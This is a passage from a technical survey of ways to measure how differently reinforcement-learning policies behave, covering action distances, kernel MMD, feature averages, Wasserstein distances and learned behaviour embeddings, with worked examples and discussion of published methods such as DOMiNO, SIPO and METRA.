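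A small difference in actions can lead to a large difference in the states visited. For example, one policy always stays in a room, while another leaves through a one-way door with probability 0.01 at each step. Beyond the door, the two would act alike. With γ = 0.99, the policy that leaves spends about half of its discounted time beyond the door, so the visitation distance is about 0.50. It spends only the other half in the room, so the action difference averaged over its visits is about 0.005. Multiplying this by the bound's factor of 99 gives 0.50. The bound is exact here, so no smaller factor would hold in general.

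Kanervisto and colleagues built a similar example on a grid of 25 cells. Their two policies choose nearly the same actions across the grid, but one never gets through a doorway to the other side. The policies are therefore nearly identical by an action distance, even though the states they visit differ widely. Kanervisto and colleagues expect the same pattern at critical moments of real tasks, such as grasping an object.

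Achiam and colleagues wanted the bound so they could limit how much one training update can harm an agent's return or safety record. The guarantee is weak at realistic settings. Their experiments used γ = 0.995 and let the average KL between successive policies reach 0.01. Average total variation is at most the square root of half the average KL, or about 0.07. Multiplying this by γ/(1 − γ), which is 199, gives a bound of about 14, but total variation can never exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Their simulated robots still stayed approximately within their safety limits, so the updates were evidently far from the worst case.

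There is no bound in the other direction, because two policies can visit the same states however much their actions differ. The two jumpers can press different buttons in every state, for an average action difference of 1, and have a visitation distance of 0, which no factor can scale up to 1. Visits can also become similar despite different actions when chance overrides the agent's choices. Kanervisto and colleagues made the moves on their grid more and more random, so that two policies that chose quite different actions both ended up moving at random. Their visits converged while their action distance stayed the same.

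For case A, the distance of zero agrees with the usual human judgement, but it depends on what the state includes. If the game's state contains the last button pressed, perhaps because the screen displays it, the two jumpers visit different states. A researcher can leave such details out, since the recorded states need not be the ones the policy acts on. For a robot in a maze, recording only its coordinates may be enough.

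### Adding a kernel

To make 1 metre count for less than 10, a distance between visits must include some notion of similar states. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, takes it from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is large when x and y are alike. Its square is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from one policy's visits, and y and y′ from the other's. The outer terms give the average similarity of two states from the same policy, and the middle term that of two states from different policies. If the policies visit the same states equally often, the terms cancel.

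A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²). It is 1 for identical states and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. With this kernel, MMD is a metric on visitation distributions. For two agents that each stand on one point, a distance d apart, it reduces to

MMD² = 2 − 2exp(−d²/2σ²).

| Bandwidth σ | MMD² for agents at 0 and 1 metres | MMD² for agents at 0 and 10 metres |
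|---|---|---|
| 0.1 metres | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 metre | 0.79 | 2.00 |
| 10 metres | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 100 metres | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With a bandwidth of 10 centimetres, both pairs are at the maximum, as they were under total variation. With 10 metres, the ranking in case B matches what a person would expect. With 100 metres, the ranking is still right, but both numbers are so small that sampling noise could hide them. If policies count as distinct when MMD² exceeds 0.5, the choice of σ determines which ones are distinct. At a bandwidth of 1 metre, the agent at 0 is distinct from both of the others, at 10 metres it is distinct only from the far one, and at 100 metres it is distinct from neither.

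A Gaussian kernel also levels off, so with a bandwidth of 1 metre, agents 10 metres apart and agents 10 kilometres apart have the same MMD. Wasserstein distances don't level off, because they use the distance between states directly.

### Averages of features

Another way to compare visits is to describe each state by a few numbers, its features φ(s), and average them over the visits:

ψ = Σ d(s) φ(s).

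The result is a short list of expected features, also called successor features. The distance between two policies is the straight-line distance ‖ψ − ψ′‖. If position is the only feature, the three policies in case B have averages of 0, 1 and 10, so the distances from the first to the others are 1 metre and 10 metres. This distance has no upper limit and doesn't require setting a bandwidth.

This distance is the MMD with kernel k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y). The Gaussian MMD also approaches it, up to a factor of σ, when the bandwidth is much larger than the distances between states. The choice of φ determines how much detail about the visitation distribution ψ keeps. At one extreme, if each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, ψ is the visitation distribution itself.

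Feature averages are convenient because a program can keep a running mean instead of estimating a distribution over millions of states. They are also useful when the reward is a weighted sum of the features, because the average reward is then the same weighted sum of the feature averages, ψ.

However, different behaviour can have the same average. An agent that stands at 0 and an agent that divides its time equally between −1 and +1 both have an expected position of 0. The distance between their expected positions is therefore zero, even though they are never in the same place and their total variation is 1. The Gaussian MMD can separate them if the bandwidth is suitable. MMD² is 0.35 at a bandwidth of 1 metre, but only 0.00007 at 10 metres, the setting that gave the most natural ranking in case B. Adding the square of the position as a feature would also separate them, with averages of 0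 and 1. But for any short list of features, some other pair of different distributions will have equal averages.

This matters for the gaits in case C. In an idealised trot and pace, each leg goes through the same cycle, and only the timing between legs differs. Diagonally opposite legs move together in a trot, while legs on the same side move together in a pace. Each joint has the same average position and velocity in both gaits, so a distance based on those averages is zero. To tell the gaits apart, φ would have to include combinations, such as the product of two legs' positions. The distributions over whole-body positions do differ between the gaits, but the total variation distance over exact positions would also be close to its maximum for two trots that differ by a millimetre.

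### Order and direction

Comparing visits to states also ignores their order. For the two guards who circle a building in opposite directions, the long-run distance between visits is therefore zero, and no choice of kernel changes this because the two distributions are identical. If both guards start at the same corner, their discounted visits differ slightly, because the corner that one reaches first is the one the other reaches last. With γ = 0.99 and four corners, the total variation between their visits is 0.005, which would probably be lost in ordinary sampling noise.

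Comparing state-action visits separates the guards completely, because one always turns left and the other right, but it would also separate the two jumpers. Comparing transitions, meaning pairs of a state and the next state, separates only the guards. They share no transitions, so their distance is 1, while the jumpers make the same transitions and have distance 0.

Researchers who train agents to imitate recordings without action labels already use transitions. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018), a classifier learns to distinguish the imitator's transitions from the expert's, and the imitator learns to make it misclassify them, which brings the two distributions closer. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of this field, lists matching transitions and matching single states as separate approaches.

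For stationary policies, the transition shares and the starting states together determine how likely every sequence of states is. Dividing each transition's share by the share of its first state gives the probability of the next state, just as dividing state-action visits by state visits gives the policy. Describing a guard who counts laps and reverses direction after every tenth would take a longer record than single transitions. Including the guard's heading in the state would also have solved the original problem, so the comparison depends on how states are described.

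### Searching for policies that go elsewhere

Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, wanted to give experts a choice of good policies. A doctor, for example, might have to choose between several small doses of a drug and one large dose. Their method trains policies one after another, each to maximise its return plus a multiple of its squared MMD from the most similar earlier policy.

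Their MMD compares runs rather than single states. It joins the states and actions from the first steps of a run into one long list of numbers and applies a Gaussian kernel to pairs of lists, which preserves the order of the steps. As with trajectory KL, the transition probabilities drop out, so an optimiser can follow this term's gradient without a model of the environment.

Four policies trained in this way reached all four goals on a plane where the goals were equally good, and two policies covered both goals on a plane with a near and a far goal. Ten ordinary training runs with different random starts also found the goals, but needed more policies. In a task with two equally good ways around an obstacle, the new method found both and the ordinary runs found only one. Two other methods for producing variety scored as very diverse on the same tasks and on simulated robots, but their policies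 earned lower and more erratic rewards. Policies that don't solve the task can easily reach a high distance.

The bandwidth was 1 in every task, which is strict for long runs. If two runs differ by only 0.1 in one coordinate at each of 1,000 steps, the squared distance between the lists is 10 and the kernel gives a similarity of 0.007, so two nearly parallel paths would count as almost unrelated. Masood and Doshi-Velez let the user compare some function of the list instead, and a well-chosen function would avoid this problem.

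They also applied the idea to treatment for low blood pressure, using records of 9,860 stays in intensive care. The policies chose among 36 combinations of fluid and drug doses. Four learned policies had an estimated value of about 9.33, against 9.29 for the clinicians, and differed in how aggressively they used the drugs. Since nobody could try the policies on patients, the method compared the probabilities they gave to the recorded treatments. With the records fixed, those probabilities differ only because the policies choose actions differently, so the result shows variety in what the policies would prescribe but not in how patients would fare.

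Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues switched to comparing expected features in 2021. They first examined an existing approach that trains policies so that a classifier can tell from a single state which policy is acting. With a perfect classifier and two policies that act equally often, this amounts to using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their visits, which has the same trouble with case B as total variation. They also showed that when a set of policies is trained to do well under the worst possible reward, a single policy can already be optimal, so this objective doesn't push the others to differ. In their experiments on simulated bodies, directly rewarding differences in expected features was important for getting distinct ways of moving.

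DOMiNO, from 2022, trains the whole set together. Zahavy and colleagues maximise the sum of each policy's squared distance, in expected features, to its nearest neighbour in the set, while every policy must keep at least a chosen fraction of the best return, such as 90%. The distance becomes a bonus that the agent can collect at each step:

bonus = φ(s, a) · (ψ − ψ′),

where ψ′ belongs to the nearest neighbour. If a walker already holds its left leg a little higher on average than its neighbour does, it earns more by holding it higher still, so small differences grow. A second version multiplies the bonus by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the current distance and ℓ₀ a target. Policies closer than the target move apart, and those beyond it move together.

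Besides the standing walker, the tasks included walking and a harder simulated body with 38 controls. Lowering the required fraction of the best return gave more varied sets of policies. To test whether variety is useful, Zahavy and colleagues changed the body or its surroundings, gave each of ten policies ten trial runs, and kept the best policy. For the larger changes, that policy earned 1.5 to 2 times as much as a single policy trained only for reward.

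Each set of features gave the higher diversity score when diversity was measured in the features used for training. Measured in joint positions and velocities, diversity was 1.21 after training with those features and 1.01 after training with features taken from inside the agent's own network. Measured in the network's features, it was 2.14 after training with joint positions and velocities and 2.35 after training with the network's features. The differences are modest, and Zahavy and colleagues take them as evidence that learned features can serve as well. Because the bonus compares only averages, it does not push apart two policies with equal expected features (ψ − ψ′ = 0), even if one stands still and the other sways evenly from side to side.

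### Estimating visits from recorded runs

All of these distances require an estimate of the visits, and for a body with many joints that is difficult. Kanervisto and colleagues compared five ways to summarise recorded states:

- dividing each dimension of the state into ten bins, counting visits to each combination, and taking the total variation;
- fitting one Gaussian to each policy's states and taking the KL in both directions;
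- training a network for each policy to tell its states from those of all the others;
- training a network to compress whole runs, and comparing the compressed versions;
- policy supervectors, their own proposal, which they adapted from software that recognises speakers.

The supervector method fits a mixture of Gaussians, usually 64 of them, to the pooled states of all policies. For each policy, it then shifts the centre of every Gaussian toward the average of that policy's nearby states. A Gaussian with n of the policy's states near it moves a fraction n/(n + 16) of the way, so a few stray visits have little effect. The distance between two policies is the sum of the squared gaps between corresponding centres, scaled by the width and weight of each Gaussian.

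The tests used five control tasks, from balancing a pole to walking on two legs. In each task, the researchers trained three agents, saved 100 versions of each policy during training, and measured the distances between versions. They checked how well the distances correlated with differences in return, how much the distances changed when calculated from fewer runs, and how much they varied when the runs were sampled again.

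The single Gaussian and the classifier networks correlated with return but needed many runs before their results settled. Supervectors gave steadier results with few runs. Bins also worked well in small problems, but the walker's 24-dimensional state produced 10²⁴ combinations and the program ran out of memory. The network that compressed whole runs was the only one of the five methods to keep the order of the states, but it performed poorly and took four days on the walker.

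These tests show that the summaries are stable, but they are weaker evidence that the summaries are accurate. The benchmark for accuracy was the same summary computed from more data, so a consistently wrong measure could pass. Return is also an odd standard, as Kanervisto and colleagues partly concede, because a behavioural distance is meant to separate policies whose returns are equal. Saved versions of one agent range from clumsy to skilled, so a measure could do well on them by tracking only the agent's progress.

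Supervectors also largely ignore how often a policy visits each region, because only the centres of the Gaussians move, and the tests would not detect this. Suppose two policies divide their time between the same two spots, one in the ratio 90 to 10 and the other 10 to 90. With a narrow Gaussian centred on each spot, no centre moves for either policy, so the supervector distance between them is zero, although their total variation is 0.8. The method could be extended to adapt the Gaussians' weights as well.

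Distances based on visited states proved awkward for controlling training. In a game where most wrong moves either did nothing or sent the agent back to the start, Kanervisto and colleagues limited how far a policy could change in one update. They judged that limiting the change in action probabilities suited the task best, though limiting the change in visits also worked better than no limit. Limiting action changes also takes less computation, because it uses states already recorded, while measuring visits requires new runs after each update. The one-sided bound suggests that this approach can work, because keeping action choices close also keeps visits close, though only loosely.

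Comparing visited states is more informative for tracking a policy during training. With the standard settings of one common training method, the distance between successive versions of the two-legged walker shrank as its return rose, with a correlation of −0.73. Pole balancing showed no such relation. In the Atari agents that Schaul and colleagues studied, preferred actions kept changing after the scores had levelled off. The tasks and training methods differ, so the two results can't be compared directly. Recording both distances during the same training run would show how much the late changes in actions affect which states an agent visits.

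## Adding a distance between states: Wasserstein measures

The agents in case B stand at 0, 1 and 10 metres. Total variation gives every pair of agents the same distance, and the Gaussian MMD ranks the pairs sensibly only with a suitable bandwidth. A Wasserstein distance extends a distance between single states, called the ground distance, to visitation distributions.

### Moving probability from one policy to another

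A visitation distribution is like sand spread over the states. Rearranging one policy's sand to match another's takes work, which is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed, so many papers call it the earth mover's distance.

A coupling is a plan for the move. It is a table Γ whose entry Γ(x, y) gives the share of probability that goes from state x to state y. Each row must add up to the share that the first policy has in x, and each column to the share that the second has in y. With ground distance c,

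W₁(d, d′) = min Σ Γ(x, y) c(x, y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and the minimum over all couplings. The 2-Wasserstein distance between action distributions follows the same recipe with squared distances and a square root at the end. If similar actions have similar effects, a small distance of that kind also keeps the next states close, by an inequality in Dus (2026), *Wasserstein Formulation of Reinforcement Learning*.

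Suppose the cells of the corridor are 1 metre apart. With γ = 0.5, both policies have a share of 0.5 in the middle cell. The other 0.5 is in the right cell for "always right" and in the left cell for "always left". One plan for turning the first distribution into the second moves the 0.5 in the right cell two metres to the left cell. Another moves both halves one metre to the left. The average distance moved is 1 metre under both plans, and no plan has a smaller average.

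In case B each agent has all its probability at one point, so only one plan exists. The distances from the agent at 0 are 1 metre and 10 metres, whereas the total variation distance was 1 in both cases. An agent that divides its time equally between −1 and +1 is 1 metre from the agent at 0, although both have the same average position.

Total variation is the Wasserstein distance we get by setting the ground distance to 1 between any two different states. If we care only about a charging pad on the first half metre, we could instead set the ground distance to 0 between two states that are both on the pad or both off it, and to 1 otherwise. The agents at 1 and 10 metres would then be at distance 0.

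### The same distance from a scoring function

A second formula gives the same number without any plan. Take a function f that assigns a score to each state, and require that the scores of two states never differ by more than the ground distance between them. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. Then

W₁(d, d′) = max (E[f(x)] − E[f(y)]),

where x comes from the first policy's visits, y from the second's, and the maximum is over all such functions. This is the dual form.

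Half of the proof takes one line. For any coupling Γ,

E[f(x)] − E[f(y)] = Σ Γ(x, y) (f(x) − f(y)) ≤ Σ Γ(x, y) c(x, y),

so no scoring function can exceed the cost of any plan. The harder half, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, is that the best function reaches the cost of the cheapest plan. In the corridor, let f be the position in metres. "Always right" has an average position of 1.5 and "always left" one of 0.5, so every plan must cost at least 1. For the agent that sways between −1 and +1, the best score is the distance from 0.

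The dual form also shows that if a reward changes by at most 1 per metre, two policies' average rewards can differ by at most the Wasserstein distance in metres. A reward for charging breaks that condition, because agents at 0.49 and 0.51 metres are 2 centimetres apart but only the first one charges.

### Routes across a grid

Fu and colleagues used a 5×5 grid to check which measures agree with human judgement. An agent crosses the grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Two routes are staircases along the diagonal, one starting with a step right and the other with a step down. A third route follows the boundary. Most people would call the staircases alike and the boundary route different. The table compares the first staircase with each of the other two routes.

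| Measure | Other staircase | Boundary route |
|---|---|---|
| KL between actions | Infinite | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon over whole trajectories | log 2 | log 2 |
| Share of moves on which the actions differ | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Straight-line distance between lists of actions | √7 | 1 |
| Straight-line distance between lists of positions | 2√2 | 2√6 |
| Earth mover's distance between positions | 5.7 | 11.3 |

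The first two action measures tie, and the other two reverse the human ordering. The two staircases meet at the start and at three cells on the diagonal, and they leave each of these cells in different directions, so they differ on four of eight moves. The boundary route leaves the staircase at the first cell and rejoins it only at the end, so it differs on one move. Counting action differences measures how often two routes separate, but not how far apart they then go. An earth mover's distance between actions doesn't fix this, because any two different actions are a distance of 1 apart, so it again gives 1/2 for the two staircases and 1/8 for the boundary route and the staircase.

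The paper's appendix computes the last row by leaving out the first and last cells and giving each of the other seven a weight of 1, so the entries are totals. Dividing by seven gives average distances of about 0.8 and 1.6 cells. The 5.7 is easy to confirm, because three of the seven cells are shared by both staircases and add nothing, while the other four each move one diagonal step, for a total of 4√2. The 11.3 is harder to reproduce, because a route along the edge of the grid that leaves the start in the other direction would give 10√2, or 14.1. The distances between lists of actions are also too small by a factor of √2, because the appendix represents "right" and "down" by arrows that are √2 apart but counts each difference as 1. Neither discrepancy changes the ordering.

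Total variation between visits would also get these three routes right, at 4/7 for the staircases and 1 for the boundary route. Fu and colleagues show its weakness by comparing the boundary route with two others that share no cells with it. One stays near the same boundary and the other doesn't, but total variation is at its maximum for both.

In Fu and colleagues' football example, an idle player's random commands can raise a measure that compares actions. As long as he stands still, they add nothing to a measure that compares the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball. Fu and colleagues argue this without reporting the scores. A distance between positions can also count irrelevant behaviour, since an idle player who jogs in circles would raise it without affecting the attack.

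### Rewarding distance from earlier policies

Fu and colleagues use such a distance in SIPO (State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization), which trains policies one after another, requiring each to be at least a minimum distance from the earlier ones. Each earlier policy has its own weight, which rises while the new policy is too close to that earlier one and falls once it is far enough away.

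The distance depends on which states the agent reaches, so an optimiser can't simply differentiate it with respect to the network's outputs. SIPO therefore pays it out as a bonus at each step. In the kernel version the bonus is

−(1/H) × E[exp(−‖s − s′‖² / 2σ²)],

where s is the current state, s′ comes from the earlier policy's visits and H is the number of steps in a run. This is a penalty for being near places where the earlier policy goes. With σ = 1 metre, the agents in case B that stand 1 metre apart have a penalty of 0.61 over a whole run, and those 10 metres apart have practically none. Beyond a few metres, moving further away earns nothing more.

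The Wasserstein version uses the dual form. A neural network learns a scoring function f that separates the new policy's states from the earlier policy's, and the bonus is

(1/H) × (f(s) − E[f(s′)]).

This bonus can keep growing with distance. Both versions join the four most recent states into one, so they keep some information about the direction of movement.

When policies are trained in sequence, an early choice can block good later ones, but Fu and colleagues prove that halving the minimum distance keeps this from lowering the total reward. If joint training finds a set of policies at least δ apart, sequential training with a minimum distance of δ/2 finds a set of the same size with at least as much total reward. Suppose it didn't. Then at some round N, the sequential method must have chosen a policy worse than each of the best N policies from joint training. The minimum distance must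 have ruled out all N of those, so each was less than δ/2 from one of the N − 1 policies already found. Two of them must then have been that close to the same policy, and by the triangle inequality they were less than δ apart, which contradicts the starting assumption. The proof requires a metric, so it covers an exact Wasserstein distance but not the kernel bonus, which is a measure of similarity with its sign reversed.

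To test whether state distance matters, Fu and colleagues replaced the Wasserstein bonus with the cross-entropy of actions and kept the rest of the method. They trained four policies on each of three football scenarios and counted distinct strategies:

| Scenario | Wasserstein distance between states | Cross-entropy of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Counter-attack, eleven players | 3.0 | 2.3 |
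| Corner kick, eleven players | 3.0 | 1.7 |

These are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.8, so the gap is large compared with the spread only for the corner kick. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers added the players' actions to the states in the kernel version, the number of strategies stayed at 3.0 with three attackers, but fell from 3.3 to 2.3 in the counter-attack and from 2.7 to 1.0 for the corner kick. With eleven players, many actions have no effect on the attack, and the optimiser can increase its bonus by changing those.

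### From states to whole runs

Like any distance between visits to states, this one ignores order, so it is zero for the two guards who circle a building in opposite directions. But the formula also works when x and y are whole trajectories. Abdullah, Pacchiano and Draief (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning*, give the equivalent of case B for trajectories. In their example, each of three policies always follows a single trajectory, and two of the trajectories are nearly the same. KL and total variation give every pair of policies the same value, while a Wasserstein distance depends on how alike the trajectories are.

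Applying a Wasserstein measure to trajectories requires a ground distance between them. A simple choice is the distance between the two agents at each step, averaged over the run. Suppose two guards walk around a square building with sides of 50 metres, starting at the same corner and moving one corner per step in opposite directions. They are together at every second step and at diagonally opposite corners, 71 metres apart, at the others, so the distance between their trajectories is about 35 metres.

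Another guard follows the first in the same direction but one corner behind. He is always 50 metres away, so the step-by-step distance puts him further from the first guard than the guard who walks the other way round. Timing may well matter that much to someone planning to slip past the guards, but it shouldn't count at all for someone asking which route a guard takes.

One remedy is to match moments of the two runs more flexibly. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) surveys such techniques, including TemporalOT (2024), which matches moments from the two runs only if they are at most a set number of steps apart. With a limit of one step, the late guard is at distance zero from the first, apart from the ends of the run, and the guard going the other way is still at 35 metres. With a limit of two steps, the guard going the other way is also at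 zero, because he and the first guard pass every corner within two steps of each other. The limit must therefore be long enough to allow for delays but short enough that a change of direction still increases the distance. TemporalOT also compares short stretches of each run instead of single moments, which helps to distinguish directions.

Comparing whole trajectories is hard, and often only one aspect of them matters. In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) reduce each trajectory to a summary, called a behavioural embedding, and take the Wasserstein distance between the two policies' embeddings. Their examples of embeddings include the final state, the list of actions, the total reward and the number of visits to each state.

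To see how much this choice matters, take two night guards at a building whose front and back doors are 20 metres apart. The first tosses a coin each evening and stands at one door all night. The second spends the first half of every night at the front and the second half at the back. The same formula then gives:

| What the formula compares | Distance between the guards |
|---|---|
| Positions, pooled over all nights | 0 |
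| Whole nights, step by step | 10 metres |
| Final positions | 10 metres |
| Shares of each night spent at the two doors | 1, out of a possible 2 |
| Total pay, at a fixed rate per hour | 0 |

Over many nights, each guard spends half his time at each door, so the pooled positions are the same. The third and fourth rows record less than whole nights but still separate the guards, because they keep one entry per night instead of pooling the nights. Pacchiano and colleagues note more generally that if the summary is a list of visit counts and the ground distance adds up the absolute differences, the Wasserstein distance is at least as large as the total difference between the policies' average counts. It can be larger because differences between runs can cancel in the averages, as they do for the first guard, but not in the distances between individual runs.

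Likelihood-based measures such as KL are also awkward to use with summaries. Many trajectories can end in the same final state, so finding that state's probability requires adding up the probabilities of all of them. Estimating a Wasserstein distance requires only the recorded summaries.

The dual form provides a training signal. Pacchiano and colleagues learn scoring functions over the summaries and add each run's weighted score to its reward. A run scores highly if its summary is common under the policy being trained and rare under the reference policy. A positive weight pushes the policies apart, and a negative weight pulls them together. Abdullah and colleagues had already used such scores to train two agents on a plane with two goals, summarising each run by the agent's horizontal position. The agents settled on different goals after about 100 updates. If one goal had been directly above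 the other, the summary would have been much the same for both, and the bonus could not have separated the agents.

Pacchiano and colleagues tested two methods. The first keeps each updated policy close to the previous one, as several standard methods do with KL. Their Wasserstein version did better than a KL version on all six simulated control tasks. The summary in these tests was the list of actions, so the result supports the change of distance but is little evidence about summaries of behaviour. The second method rewards a policy for moving away from its predecessors. In two tasks a wall blocked the direct path to a goal, so an agent that moved straight toward the goal got stuck. Only their method, of those tested, reached the goal in both. For the four-legged robot in one of these tasks, the summary was the reward still to come at each step of the run. This was useful for getting round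 a wall, but two different gaits with the same speed would be at distance zero.

### Choosing the ground distance

Two robots on opposite sides of a wall may be 1 metre apart in a straight line, but if the nearest door is 20 metres away, one would have to travel about 40 metres to reach the other. The travel distance is more relevant if the robots deliver parcels, while the straight-line distance matters more if they listen for leaks in the wall.

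*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) measures the distance between two states as the number of steps an agent needs to get from one to the other. Unlike straight-line distance, this doesn't depend on how the state is described, so it also works for camera images, where a change in lighting can alter thousands of pixels even if the robot has barely moved.

METRA trains a robot without any reward from a task, and the aim is to find varied behaviours. It learns a map φ from states to a short list of numbers and requires that states one step apart have values of φ at most 1 apart. By the triangle inequality, states n steps apart then have values at most n apart. Each run has a randomly chosen direction z, and for a move from s to s′ the robot earns

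(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

so it tries to go as far as it can in that direction. Because φ has few numbers to work with, training favours whatever takes the most steps to change. A four-legged robot can move its legs from one pose to another in a few steps but needs many to cross the floor, so φ mainly records where the robot is. Park and colleagues point out that the ground distance in this way decides which behaviours the robot learns first.

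The METRA paper compares its method with 11 others on simulated robots. One was similar but used straight-line distance. It learned to move about when given positions and joint angles as numbers, but failed when given camera images. METRA was the only method that learned varied ways of travelling from images for both a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The floor was coloured so that the robots could tell their location from the images.

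In Case C, two walkers with different gaits take the same path at the same speed. The Wasserstein distance between them is zero if the ground distance covers only body position, but not if it covers joint angles. Take a simplified trot and pace in which each leg is either 20 degrees forward or 20 degrees back. Any pose in the trot differs from any pose in the pace by 40 degrees in two legs, so the straight-line distance between the poses is 57 degrees, and so is the Wasserstein distance between the gaits. Two trots whose legs swing by 20 and 21 degrees are only 2 degrees apart. Average joint angles gave zero for the trot and the pace, and total variation gave its maximum for both comparisons, so the Wasserstein distance is better than either here.

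A ground distance over the full state combines joint angles with position, so someone again has to choose how to weight the different units. Measuring distance by the number of steps needed to get from one state to another sets the weights automatically, but they aren't always useful. If a robot can switch from a trotting pose to a pacing pose in 25 steps but needs 5,000 steps to cross a field, the difference in gait hardly affects the result. That weighting is more useful to a delivery company than to an engineer choosing a gait.

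The number of steps between two states can also depend on the direction. A walking robot may need 10 steps to fall over and 200 to get up again. Such a distance isn't symmetric, so it isn't a metric. METRA represents it by an ordinary distance between values of φ, which cannot exceed the smaller of the two numbers. Standing and lying on the floor therefore count as at most 10 steps apart, even if the robot can't get up again. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem for environments with many one-way changes and suggest using an asymmetric distance instead. A measure would need that change to register that an accident is irreversible.

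Sometimes no ground distance between two agents' states makes sense, for example because one agent has legs and the other has wheels. Zhu and colleagues describe the Gromov–Wasserstein distance for such cases. It requires only a distance within each agent's own set of states, and is computed by finding a coupling that matches states so that pairs close together for one agent correspond to pairs close together for the other. However, it doesn't depend on where the states are. "Always left" and "always right" get a distance of zero because they are mirror images of each other. Any two of the three agents in case B also get a distance of zero, because each occupies a single point and so has no internal distances to compare.

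### Estimating the distance from recorded runs

In practice, researchers have samples of states instead of exact distributions. The obvious method gives each recorded state equal weight and finds the plan that moves one sample onto the other with the smallest average distance. If the states are single numbers and the samples have equal size, it is enough to sort both lists and average the gaps between values at the same position. In general, the exact calculation for N states per policy takes time proportional to about N³ log N, so ten times as many states take more than a thousand times as long.

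Sampling error is a bigger problem in high dimensions, because states in one sample rarely have close counterparts in another, even when both samples come from the same policy. Suppose a state consists of 30 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two random states are then typically 7.7 apart, and even the closest of 1,000 random states is usually about 5 away. Comparing a policy with itself using two samples of 1,000 states would therefore give a distance of at least about 5, when the true distance is zero. The error with n samples in d dimensions shrinks only like n^(−1/d) once d exceeds 2, so halving it in 30 dimensions could take 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as many samples. A walker's joints don't move independently, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller, but the error can still exceed the difference of interest. MMD with a fixed Gaussian kernel doesn't have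 this problem, since four times as many samples halve its error in any number of dimensions.

A common way to save computing time is entropic smoothing. It adds a penalty to the cost of a coupling:

Σ Γ(x, y) c(x, y) + ε × KL(Γ ‖ d × d′),

where d × d′ is the coupling that pairs states at random. The penalty spreads each state's probability over several destinations, and fast iterative methods can then find the best coupling. But the answer is biased. Compare a guard who spends half his time at each of two doors, 20 metres apart, with an exact copy of himself. The true distance is 0. With ε = 20 metres, the best smoothed plan sends 27% of the probability to the wrong door, at a transport cost of 5.4 metres. With ε = 5 metres that cost is only 0.4 metres, but a smaller ε makes the calculation slower and less stable. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting ε according to the typical ground distance.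 They also describe a correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, which subtracts half of each policy's smoothed distance from itself. It is zero for identical distributions, though it isn't a metric.

Another shortcut is to project the states onto many random lines, compute the one-dimensional distance on each, and average the results. This sliced Wasserstein distance takes much less computation, but a difference that appears along only a few directions can nearly vanish in the average.

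SIPO avoids couplings by training a network as the scoring function of the dual form. The network's output must not change too steeply, so Fu and colleagues clip every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01. This limits the slope but doesn't set the limit to 1. In case B, a network with a single weight could reach a slope of only 0.01, so it would give distances of 0.01 and 0.10 instead of 1 and 10, which have the right ratio but aren't in metres. With more layers, the scale depends on the network's size and shape, so distances from different networks can't be compared directly. A badly trained network also gives too small a distance, because it misses differences that a better scoring function would find. Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Wasserstein Natural Gradients for Reinforcement Learning*, make the related point that the scoring functions of Pacchiano and colleagues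 are most accurate when the policies change slowly between updates.

A trained scoring function can handle noise in the state better than a plan between samples. Adding pure noise to the state doesn't change the exact Wasserstein distance, because the noise has the same distribution for both policies. In a plan between samples, mismatched noise still adds to the measured distance, but the scoring network can learn to ignore it. When Fu and colleagues added as many random numbers to the football state as it already contained, SIPO still found three strategies out of four.

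Zhu and colleagues discuss other ways to control the slope, such as penalising it directly. These usually measure slope using the straight-line distance between inputs, which brings back the straight-line ground distance even where another would suit the task better. Computing a coupling instead allows any ground distance. According to the survey, poorly chosen ground distances are still among the main reasons these methods fail, and transport between whole trajectories at scale remains an open problem. A run of 1,000 steps with 24 numbers per state is a point in 24,000 dimensions, so most methods compress runs before comparing them.

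## Embeddings of behaviour learned from data

In the behavioural embeddings of Pacchiano and colleagues, a person chooses which details of each run to keep, for example by recording only where it ends. A neural network can instead learn from recorded runs how to turn each run or policy into a short list of numbers. The distance between two lists then serves as the distance between two behaviours.

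Such a network keeps whatever information its training signal rewards. Suppose two robots wander over the same 10-metre floor, but one always holds its left hand a millimetre higher. A network that learns to reconstruct recordings can ignore the hand with almost no increase in error. A network that learns to tell the two robots apart must use the hand, because it is the only difference between them. A network that learns from people's judgements of similarity would probably treat the robots as identical, because nobody would notice the hand.

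### Reconstruction

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a recording into a few numbers, called the code, and the decoder produces an approximate copy of the recording from the code. Training reduces the difference between the copy and the original. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simpler, linear method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

Quality-diversity algorithms use such codes to search for many good solutions that behave differently. They describe each solution by a few numbers, called a behaviour descriptor, such as the position where a robot ends up. A common version, MAP-Elites, divides the range of descriptor values into cells and keeps the best solution it finds for each cell. AURORA, the method of *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021), learns the descriptor, so nobody has to design one.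 It first tries out new robot controllers and stores those that fill gaps in its collection. It then retrains the encoder on the sensor data collected so far, recomputes the descriptor of every stored controller, and then repeats both steps. The distance between two controllers' descriptors can therefore change even when the controllers stay the same.

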